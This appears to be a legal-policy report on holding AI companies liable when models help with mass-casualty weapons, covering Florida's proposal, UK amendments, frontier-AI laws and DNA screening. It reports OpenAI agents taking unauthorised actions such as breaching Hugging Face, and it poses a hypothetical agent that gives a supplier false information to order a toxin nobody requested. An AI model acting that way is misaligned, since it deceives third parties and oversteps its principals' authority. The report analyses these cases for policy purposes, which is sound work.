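In the private suits over the shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. By October it was asking a federal court to dismiss three of them. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the law on defective products therefore does not apply. The plaintiffs could win even if the criminal investigation fails, because negligence does not require intent and civil cases have a lower standard of proof.

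On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. It would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes a system, including those with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of business in Florida. His office released no full text and did not specify what a company would have to know or intend to be liable, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that legislators will not consider any bill until March unless somebody calls a special session.

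The most important thing about the proposal is that it lacks a fault element. If a company were guilty whenever its system "participates" in a crime, it could commit an offence because the system answered a harmless-looking question. But the new law would add little to existing complicity law except new penalties if prosecutors had to prove that managers knew about the plan.

The criminal investigation has widened to include the killings of two University of South Florida students, after police learned that the suspect had used ChatGPT. The investigation was still open in September, when Uthmeier expected to issue more subpoenas, according to FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI since then. Other prosecutors have so far preferred to use persuasion. On 3 December a national coalition of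 them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking for stronger safeguards against gun violence, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

Prosecutors would find it easier to prove that the company was aware of the general risk in a weapons case than in the Florida case, because leading developers test whether their models can help people make biological and chemical weapons. But the user would also need materials and skill, which would make it harder to prove how much the chatbot contributed.

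### The House of Lords amendment

British legislators tried a different approach, which would have punished a company for supplying an unsafe chatbot, even without proof that it meant to help anyone. On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted by 203 to 148 for amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill from Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for online safety. She cited research by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate finding that eight out of ten chatbots tested would help plan violence.

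The offence covered chatbots that produce content promoting terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it also covered other harmful material, such as encouragement of suicide or eating disorders. Companies would have had to assess and address these risks before making a chatbot available in the United Kingdom. The maximum sentence was five years in prison, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). In a later debate, Lord Clement-Jones described the amendments as "strict offences" that would also make senior executives personally liable (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

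The amendments did not single out biological or chemical weapons, but a chatbot that explained how to make one would probably have fallen under terrorism or public safety. Prosecutors would not have needed to find anyone who had made a weapon, because the offence concerned supplying the chatbot.

The government preferred to bring AI services under the Online Safety Act 2023, which a regulator enforces mainly through civil penalties. The House of Commons rejected the Lords amendments, and on 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on them. The bill has since become the Crime and Policing Act 2026, apparently without the offence she proposed. RPC still called the offence a proposal in June, but the firm's account of the bill's progress was out of date.

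### Four possible offences for weapons cases

A legislature could create several kinds of offence to hold AI companies liable when their systems help people to make mass-casualty weapons. An offence of knowing assistance would apply the ordinary law of complicity to AI, perhaps with clearer rules on whose knowledge counts. An offence of reckless release would punish a company for making a model available, or keeping it available, while aware of a serious and unjustified risk that it would help people to make such weapons.

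A failure-to-prevent offence would be based on section 7 of the UK Bribery Act 2010, which makes a company guilty if a person associated with it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to show that any manager knew about the bribe. A safety-duty offence would punish a company for skipping a specific precaution, such as a required test, whether or not anyone misused the model.

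The differences are easiest to see in three cases. In each, a user makes a toxin with an AI model's help and attacks a crowd.

- **The unaware company:** it tested its chatbot and installed reasonable safeguards, but the user disguised his purpose and no employee saw the conversation.
- **The warned company:** its safety team reported that a named user had got past the safeguards and was planning an attack, and a senior manager left the account open to avoid losing a customer.
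- **The open-weight developer:** it published a model's weights with safeguards in place, and strangers later removed them.

| Offence | Unaware company | Warned company | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing assistance | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
| Reckless release | Not guilty | Guilty if the manager understood the risk | Depends on what it knew about the model without safeguards |
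| Failure to prevent | Guilty unless it proves reasonable procedures | Almost certainly guilty | Depends on its precautions before release |
| Breach of a safety duty | Not guilty if it did the required tests | Guilty if the duty includes acting on reports | Guilty only if it broke a rule on release |

Knowing assistance is both the fairest and the narrowest of these offences. Even the warned company could argue that it lacked intent, because its manager wanted to keep a customer and may have hoped that the attack would fail. In England, the belief-based offence in the Serious Crime Act largely removes that argument. In the United States, prosecutors would ask the jury to infer intent from the company's decision to continue helping, much as in *Direct Sales*.

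Liability for reckless release covers more cases because it does not require knowledge of a particular user. It is hardest to apply to developers who publish their models' weights. These developers know that others can remove the safeguards, so a court should consider what the model could do without them. If the developer's own tests showed that the model could then guide beginners through making a weapon, publishing it would be hard to justify. Publication would be easier to justify if someone else added the dangerous ability by training the model on specialist data, especially if the developer had no reason to expect that training to work.

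The "failure to prevent" offence does not carry over easily to AI companies. The Bribery Act covers bribes by employees, agents and others who perform services for the company, and the bribe must be meant to benefit the company. Someone who uses an AI system to poison people does not work for the AI company, which gains at most a subscription fee from the crime. A weapons version of the offence would need to cover customers, which is a much wider responsibility. It should at least require proof that the AI made a significant contribution to the crime. Otherwise, a company could be prosecuted because its chatbot gave a murderer trivial help.

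The safety duty is the only design that works reliably before an attack. It also avoids the argument over whether the user could have found the same information elsewhere. However, if the legislature chose the wrong tests, a company could run all of them and still release a dangerous model.

The best approach is probably to impose a safety duty on companies, backed by large fines, and to reserve prison for individuals who knowingly assist a weapon-maker or recklessly release a model they know to be dangerous. Legislatures could later add a failure-to-prevent offence for chatbots that companies run themselves, where they can see and stop misuse.

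### When an AI agent does something nobody intended

All these examples include a guilty user, but a case involving an AI agent may not have one. Suppose a scientist asks an agent to restock a laboratory for legitimate research. The agent identifies a restricted toxin as useful, gives a supplier false information and orders it. The scientist did not ask for the toxin, and the developer did not want the agent to order it.

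The main weapons offences require knowledge or a hostile purpose, which the scientist and the company both lack. Complicity fails because nobody has committed a crime for the company to assist. The rule about innocent agents does not apply either, because no guilty person is acting through the agent.

*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's request for an injunction cites a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, an attack on the RubyGems coding service and access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. None of these incidents involved weapons, but they show that agents can take unauthorised actions in the real world.

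mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, a programmer's blog post, argues that such incidents follow foreseeably from deliberate design choices and that the companies therefore intended them. This stretches the meaning of intention too far. English courts let a jury infer intention from foresight only if the result was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. A developer who knows that one task in a million may go wrong has foreseen a risk, which is the language of recklessness. The argument does become stronger with repetition, since a company that has already investigated several similar incidents can hardly say that the next one was unforeseeable.

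Liability may also begin when a person learns what has happened. If the scientist notices the toxin in a delivery and keeps it without authorisation, he may commit a possession offence from that moment. If the developer learns that its agents are placing such orders and leaves the agents running, prosecutors can rely on what its managers knew from then on.

A safety duty is the most suitable tool for the period before anyone knows what an agent is doing. The law could require companies to test agents for unauthorised purchases, limit their access to dangerous suppliers and keep records of their actions. The crime would be failing to take these precautions, so the court would not have to pretend that the agent had a guilty mind. If the company had taken them all and the agent still ordered the toxin, nobody would deserve a criminal conviction, although a civil court might make the company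 pay for any harm.

### Objections to prosecuting AI companies

Companies that fear prosecution may make their systems refuse far too many requests. A chatbot that declined every question about toxins would frustrate doctors, students and vaccine researchers, while a determined attacker might switch to an open-weight model. Ramsden and Loring point out that courts have long been wary of requiring online services to monitor everyone or suppress lawful speech, and in the United States the constitutional limits on punishing speech add to this concern. A knowledge requirement considerably reduces the risk of excessive refusals, since a company can avoid liability by acting on what it learns. For the broader offences, the legislature could limit liability to significant help with mass-casualty weapons and protect access for vetted researchers.

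More worryingly, criminal liability could discourage safety testing. A published warning that a model may help people to make weapons would be useful evidence of recklessness, so lawyers might advise a company to test less, write less down or publish nothing. The Florida subpoena gives lawyers a reason to be cautious. Requiring companies to test would largely remove the advantage of not knowing the risks. Legislators could also prevent prosecutors from using a good-faith safety test as their only proof of fault. That protection should not cover what the company did after the test, or a developer could excuse a dangerous release by publishing an honest report about it.

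The Florida proposal and the Lords amendments both set vague standards. An engineer cannot easily tell when a system "participates" in a crime, or how much risk a company must remove before its chatbot is safe enough. The Bribery Act left "adequate procedures" similarly open, but it required the government to publish guidance. AI changes faster than anti-bribery training does, so guidance alone may not be enough. One solution is to let a regulator order a company to fix a specific danger, and to make disobeying the order a crime. The company would then know exactly what it had to do, but the regulator would need the expertise to find the danger and the legal power to order a fix before a user exploited the danger.

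## Legal duties on developers of advanced AI models

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have passed laws that impose safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. The laws identify these models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer can breach such a duty by failing to run a required test, reporting late or making a false statement, whether or not anyone makes a weapon. None of the four makes breaching these duties a crime.

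| Law | Who it covers | How it treats weapons risk | Enforcer | Maximum penalty in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | CBRN is a named systemic risk | European Commission | Administrative fine: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people | State attorney general | Civil: $1 million per violation |
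| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Close to California's definition | Attorney general; new office in the financial regulator | None until 1 January 2027; then civil, $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | General risk to life and safety; weapons not singled out | Science ministry | Administrative: 30 million won (about $20,000), during a grace period on fines |

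### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The preamble mentions CBRN risks, including lower barriers to weapons development. But the Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, supplies much of this detail. Companies that sign must assess CBRN risks, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a safety report when they release a model. If a model is involved in a death, they must report the incident within ten days. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with Article 55.

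The Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine them if they refuse. In a weapons case, such an order could matter more than the fine for the original breach, because the Commission could issue it before anyone had misused the model.

### What the American states and South Korea require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers' main duties are to publish a framework for managing risk, explain how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent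 risk of death or serious injury.

Like the researchers' measure of uplift, the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

*California SB 53* (2025) lets each company write its own safety standards. In the bill's findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". According to a bill analysis by the Legislature, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. This makes published commitments enforceable, but a company could comply by following a framework that requires little of it.

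Before the bill passed, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. As a result, if a chatbot gave a man expert help with a weapon and the police arrested him before he hurt anyone, the company might not have to report it. Regulators would want to know about such a case because another user might succeed.

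A similar gap has already appeared in cybersecurity. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hacking by OpenAI's models, and that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

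New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The main differences are New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its dedicated oversight office. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

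South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can fine a developer for breaching these duties only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The Act's prison sentence applies to people who leak secrets they learned while serving on the national AI committee, not to developers.

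### Whether US federal law displaces state law

No federal statute displaces these state laws. The Congressional Research Service confirmed in November 2026 that Congress had enacted no law giving the government broad powers to regulate AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

Congress could still change this. A House draft from June by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call (2026), in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats will control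 both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

### Promises without legal force

For now, the federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangers including biosecurity and chemical threats, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the process.

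Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duties and originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to hold a board committee review by the same date. Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring them by signing a contract.

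The government also has a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the text of this process. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the review includes weapons tests or what happens if a model fails them.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models for these dangers, but the government has no specific power to act on a bad result. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the government could delay or prohibit a model's release if the institute found a serious risk that it would help people make CBRN weapons. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied that AI should be regulated "at the point of use". He cited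 procurement law, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and existing legislation on chemical and biological incidents. Neither would obviously stop a company from releasing a chatbot to the public.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was also asked whether the government had set thresholds for dangerous weapons capabilities. Narayan said his department did not set them, because the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage those risks. He did not say whether any of the four had set any. Ministers might be able to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but its emergency powers require an emergency that has happened or is about to happen, so a worrying test result might not be enough.

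### Biological design tools

The EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so a specialised biological tool can fall outside them however dangerous it is. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine ESM3, a model that designs proteins and predicts their structure and function. Anyone can download its smallest version. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it.

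The Commission's guidance on the Act is the main obstacle to treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Under the guidance, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not meet the second condition. The guidance also gives models of weather or "physical systems" as examples that fall outside the definition. Excluding protein models is odd because the Act's own criteria for designating systemic-risk models mention biological sequences as a type of input and output.

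Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 as a systemic risk. The Commission could also rewrite the non-binding guidance without new legislation. Amending the Act so that a specialised model could qualify directly would be legally safer but much slower.

Even without the language test, the guidance might not cover the version of ESM3 that people can download. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ training operations to ESM3's smallest model, but its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reported that figure for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens (units of data) and by six. For the smallest model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, this gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, far below the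 guidance's threshold. A threshold designed for chatbots is a poor measure of danger in biology, where a small model trained on the right data may be very capable.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous these tools are. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on subjective judgment, and they cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale also removed viral data from the training set of its open model. This uncertainty is a reason to require a risk assessment before release. An assessment would produce better evidence without banning a tool that vaccine researchers use.

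American law has the same gap. Even the largest ESM3 model used about a hundredth of the computing needed to fall under California's law. According to the Congressional Research Service, a July 2026 federal policy on high-risk biology generally does not prohibit purely computational research, including model development. The federal policy on synthesis screening places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of design tools.

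### Open-weight models from abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers who put a model on the EU market, and its preamble treats a direct download as one way of doing so. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. If a Chinese company published an open-weight model with systemic risk on a website that Europeans can use, it would have the same safety duties as a French company and would need a representative in the EU.

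Enforcing those duties is much harder. A company with no staff, property or paying customers in Europe can ignore a fine. The Commission might persuade websites to remove the model, but it cannot recover copies people have already downloaded. Somebody who then strips out the safeguards will usually have no duties of their own, because the Commission's guidance generally treats a person who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

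California's revenue threshold creates a further gap, because a foreign laboratory with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the heavier duties even if its model is as capable as those of the largest American companies. Revenue reasonably measures what a company can afford to spend on compliance, but it has little to do with how much its model could help someone make a weapon.

The best time to control an open-weight model is before its release, when usually only the developer's home state can reliably act. Other states can ban the model or punish people who use it for weapons, but neither measure will stop a determined user with a private copy.

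### Whether these duties satisfy international law

The Biological Weapons Convention requires "necessary measures" and Resolution 1540 requires "effective" laws, and a state could meet both standards in several ways. But none of these AI laws could replace the criminal offences that the resolution requires for making weapons or assisting those who make them.

The EU's system is the strongest of the four at prevention. It requires companies to reduce weapons risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can take a model off the market. If the Commission used these powers competently, the EU's member states would have a good argument that they had taken reasonable care over large chatbots. Their argument would be weaker for biological design tools, which the law mostly does not cover.

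California's law would be harder to defend as an effective measure by itself. It gives the authorities information they need to act, but no express power to stop a release. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, stresses the importance of how California implements the law. It would be a much better preventive measure if the authorities vigorously checked companies' frameworks rather than simply collecting them.

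International law treats the United States as one state, so the United States can rely on what California and New York do. Congress would therefore take a risk if it overrode their laws without replacing them. The Accord is some evidence of diligence, particularly if the auditors do serious work, but a government that relied only on promises would have little evidence of its own diligence if a company broke them.

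Britain faces a different difficulty, because ministers warned by the AI Security Institute could hardly claim ignorance but might have no quick legal means of responding. The lack of a specific power does not in itself put Britain in breach, since a company might agree to delay its model or Parliament might legislate quickly. But if the company refused and ministers had not planned for that, the government would struggle to show that it had taken all necessary measures.

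### Civil or criminal penalties

Civil and administrative penalties let a regulator act sooner than a prosecutor could, because the regulator usually has a lower standard of proof to meet and does not need to find a guilty individual. That speed is useful when a company may release its next model within months. Civil penalties also encourage more candour than criminal penalties do, because an engineer is less likely to report a dangerous result if the report could send a colleague to prison.

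The case for criminal penalties is that some of these fines are tiny, but that is a reason to raise the fines before turning to criminal law. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is less than an hour's revenue, and South Korea's is about a minute's. Such a company might save far more by skipping a test and releasing its model early. Fines set as a percentage of revenue work better than fixed sums. The EU's maximum is set this way, and for the same company it would be $300 million, which is large enough to get the board's attention.

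Even a large fine falls on the company, so an executive who hid a test result may face no personal penalty. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is a useful precedent because a senior manager who fails to prevent certain information offences by the company can face up to two years in prison. A similar offence for AI could cover managers who knowingly give a regulator false weapons test results or destroy test results. An engineer who honestly reported an alarming result would not be liable, because the offence would punish concealment.

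## Controls on synthetic DNA, dangerous materials and exports

Even when a government cannot control how someone uses an AI model, it can control the materials that person would need to build a weapon. A person can run an open-weight model on a private computer without anyone else seeing the requests, and the safeguards on a company's own chatbot can fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had got around its biosecurity safeguards, although they were working scientists and the company did not assert that they intended harm. To turn a design into a weapon, someone still has to obtain DNA, chemicals or nuclear material, often from a business that the authorities can inspect and punish.

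Synthetic DNA is most closely connected to AI because customers order it by sending a digital sequence, which may come straight from a design tool. Laboratories can also print DNA themselves with a benchtop synthesiser. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes controls on DNA synthesis and exports as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but warns that the authorities lack the capacity to enforce them properly.

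### How synthesis screening works

In synthesis screening, the supplier first checks who the customer is and whether they belong to a genuine organisation with a use for the product. Software then compares the order with known "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders are not flagged and go into production.

If the software flags an order, a trained employee reviews it and may ask the customer to explain the work. A vaccine laboratory can usually show that it has a legitimate need. If a new customer with no institutional affiliation orders the same sequence and cannot explain why, the supplier should refuse the order and report it to the authorities. The supplier also keeps records so that investigators can later trace what a suspect bought.

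DNA screening software is fairly accurate. The California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) cites a comparison of six tools in which each detected more than 95% of the dangerous sequences in a government test set. AI makes screening harder because design tools can produce proteins that look unlike any known threat. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that some AI-redesigned proteins had got past screening software, and the software's makers updated it. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four updated tools. Two performed robustly without further changes, and further upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other ways of screening.

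AI tools could mark biological designs as they create them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A DNA supplier could look for the watermark, but would find it only if the design tool's developer had adopted the system.

Good screening software is also of little use if the supplier ignores the result or accepts a false identity. The California committee describes a test in which researchers ordered sequences of concern for customers of varying legitimacy. They found that a supplier's statement of compliance or membership of the industry's screening consortium did not guarantee that it would refuse to ship such sequences to fraudulent companies. Governments therefore have good reason to test suppliers rather than rely on their promises.

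### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, replacing a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The requirements take effect in stages, with the last due in October 2027.

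Under the policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and verify the screening services, while the health department will maintain the public list of suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) to a verified screener. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Certification therefore means that a supplier has an approved system, not that an official has approved each order.

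NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that new benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except during limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST will also test suppliers and screeners by posing as an adversary.

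The penalties depend on federal funding because this is an executive policy. Only Congress can create a federal crime, but the government can attach conditions to its grants. A grantee that breaks them can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue people who obtain its money by fraud. Someone who knowingly lied to a federal agency about compliance could already be prosecuted under the general false-statements law.

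The policy does not bind people who buy DNA with their own money, or suppliers that sell only to private customers. Some companies may screen all their customers because they also serve universities, but the policy does not require them to. Yet an AI system might matter most to someone working alone at home, who has no colleagues to ask for help.

Experts gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines do not cover those already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines.

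### The July research policy

A separate policy, issued by the United States Government (2026) on 20 July, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. An independent panel must review any project that might meet this definition before an agency can fund it.

The policy generally does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy does apply when scientists propose to make or modify an agent from a computer design and the work meets the definition. A biologist with a federal grant may therefore use AI to design a more dangerous virus without breaching this policy, but may not use the grant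 to make it.

This approach protects useful modelling and makes sense if the physical step is hard and someone monitors it. It is weaker if the designer publishes the result and someone without a federal grant makes it. Stopping such research nationwide would require legislation from Congress, according to the policy. The policy does create a White House group to monitor AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with an outright ban on funding research that uses AI.

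### Laws that would cover every customer

AI companies have asked for a wider screening law. An open letter of 3 June 2026, reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included life scientists, national security experts, former White House officials and, according to Nextgov, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The letter warned of a "real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. AI companies have an interest in moving some of the burden to DNA suppliers, but some suppliers signed too.

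Congress has not yet passed a law requiring synthetic DNA screening. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to conduct screening, and would add audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate and House proposals and pass them early in the session that begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills then, because unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends.

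California acted first, when its governor signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026. The law covers companies that make synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in California or sell them to customers there, even if those customers receive no federal money. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues, up from $1,000 in an earlier version. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the law creates no crime. It does not regulate customers, so a buyer who lies to a supplier does not violate it.

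AB 1864 requires companies to follow the federal framework of September 2024 and excludes later versions unless the state legislature adopts them. The White House replaced that framework five weeks after the governor signed the law, so a company that sells to both Californians and federal grantees must now follow two sets of rules. The two overlap heavily but could diverge as NIST writes new standards. Governor Newsom had warned of such a patchwork when he vetoed an earlier screening bill. The state justice department expected to spend about $2.3 million a year on enforcement, more than the roughly $1.8 million it could recover from one company that broke the law every day for a year.

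Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, identifies parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission has included screening in its biotechnology proposal, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). The proposal will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. Unlike American grant conditions, an EU regulation could apply to every supplier in the market.

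### Offences for possessing dangerous materials

Possessing some dangerous materials without permission is a crime, whatever the owner intends. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program lists certain pathogens and toxins, and laboratories must register before they handle them. Someone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years. A separate offence for the smallpox virus expressly includes synthesising it and carries a minimum sentence of 25 years. In Britain, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires the occupiers of premises to notify the government before they keep or use listed pathogens or toxins. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse is a crime.

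Chemical controls are strictest for the substances in Schedule 1 of the CWC, which have been used as weapons or have few peaceful uses. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires a licence to make, use or possess them even for a permitted purpose. Schedules 2 and 3 include chemicals that industry needs in larger quantities. Governments control these mainly through declarations, inspections and trade restrictions, so prosecutors will usually need evidence of a hostile purpose.

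Nuclear material is the easiest case because a private person has no ordinary reason to own plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Under US law, wilfully possessing such material without a licence carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to harm the United States.

Prosecutors can prove these offences without showing what a suspect meant when he questioned a chatbot, but the offences depend on lists. An AI tool might help someone design an agent that resembles nothing on the list. The Congressional Research Service finds that, beyond the Select Agent Program, the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties. Prosecutors could still use the biological weapons offence in section 175, which has no list, but they would have to prove a hostile purpose or the lack of a peaceful one. Until they could prove this, someone might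 keep the new agent without registering it or passing a security check.

A longer list would help only with known agents. Registration could instead depend on what an agent does, such as whether it can spread between people and cause serious disease. The July policy already classifies research by its likely effects rather than by a list, although it applies only through funding. Under the 2024 screening framework, suppliers were also to start flagging sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even those from unregulated organisms. A criminal law would need to be more precise than a funding rule, because a scientist may not know how a new agent behaves until after making it. The law could require scientists to report a dangerous result promptly and punish only those who knowingly fail to do so.

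### Exporting models, software and advice

Resolution 1540 requires states to control exports of weapons-related materials, and most export laws also cover technical information. Emailing a technical file abroad can be an export, and so can giving a foreign colleague access to it on a server. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

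Whether the sender needs a licence depends first on whether the item is on a control list. Governments draw much of their lists from agreements among exporting countries, such as the Australia Group for chemical and biological items. Since 2021 the American list has included certain software for DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital data. A chatbot or a general protein model does not fit that description. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the unpublished weights of the most powerful AI models to its list, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

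Catch-all rules apply to items that are not on any control list. An American exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the export regulations if it knows that the recipient will use the item to develop or make biological or chemical weapons. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by ignoring obvious warnings. The government can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence. EU law is similar, but an exporter that learns of a weapons use must notify the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence.

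A separate American rule covers people who personally support a foreign weapons programme, including by providing services. The following table shows how these American rules apply to AI.

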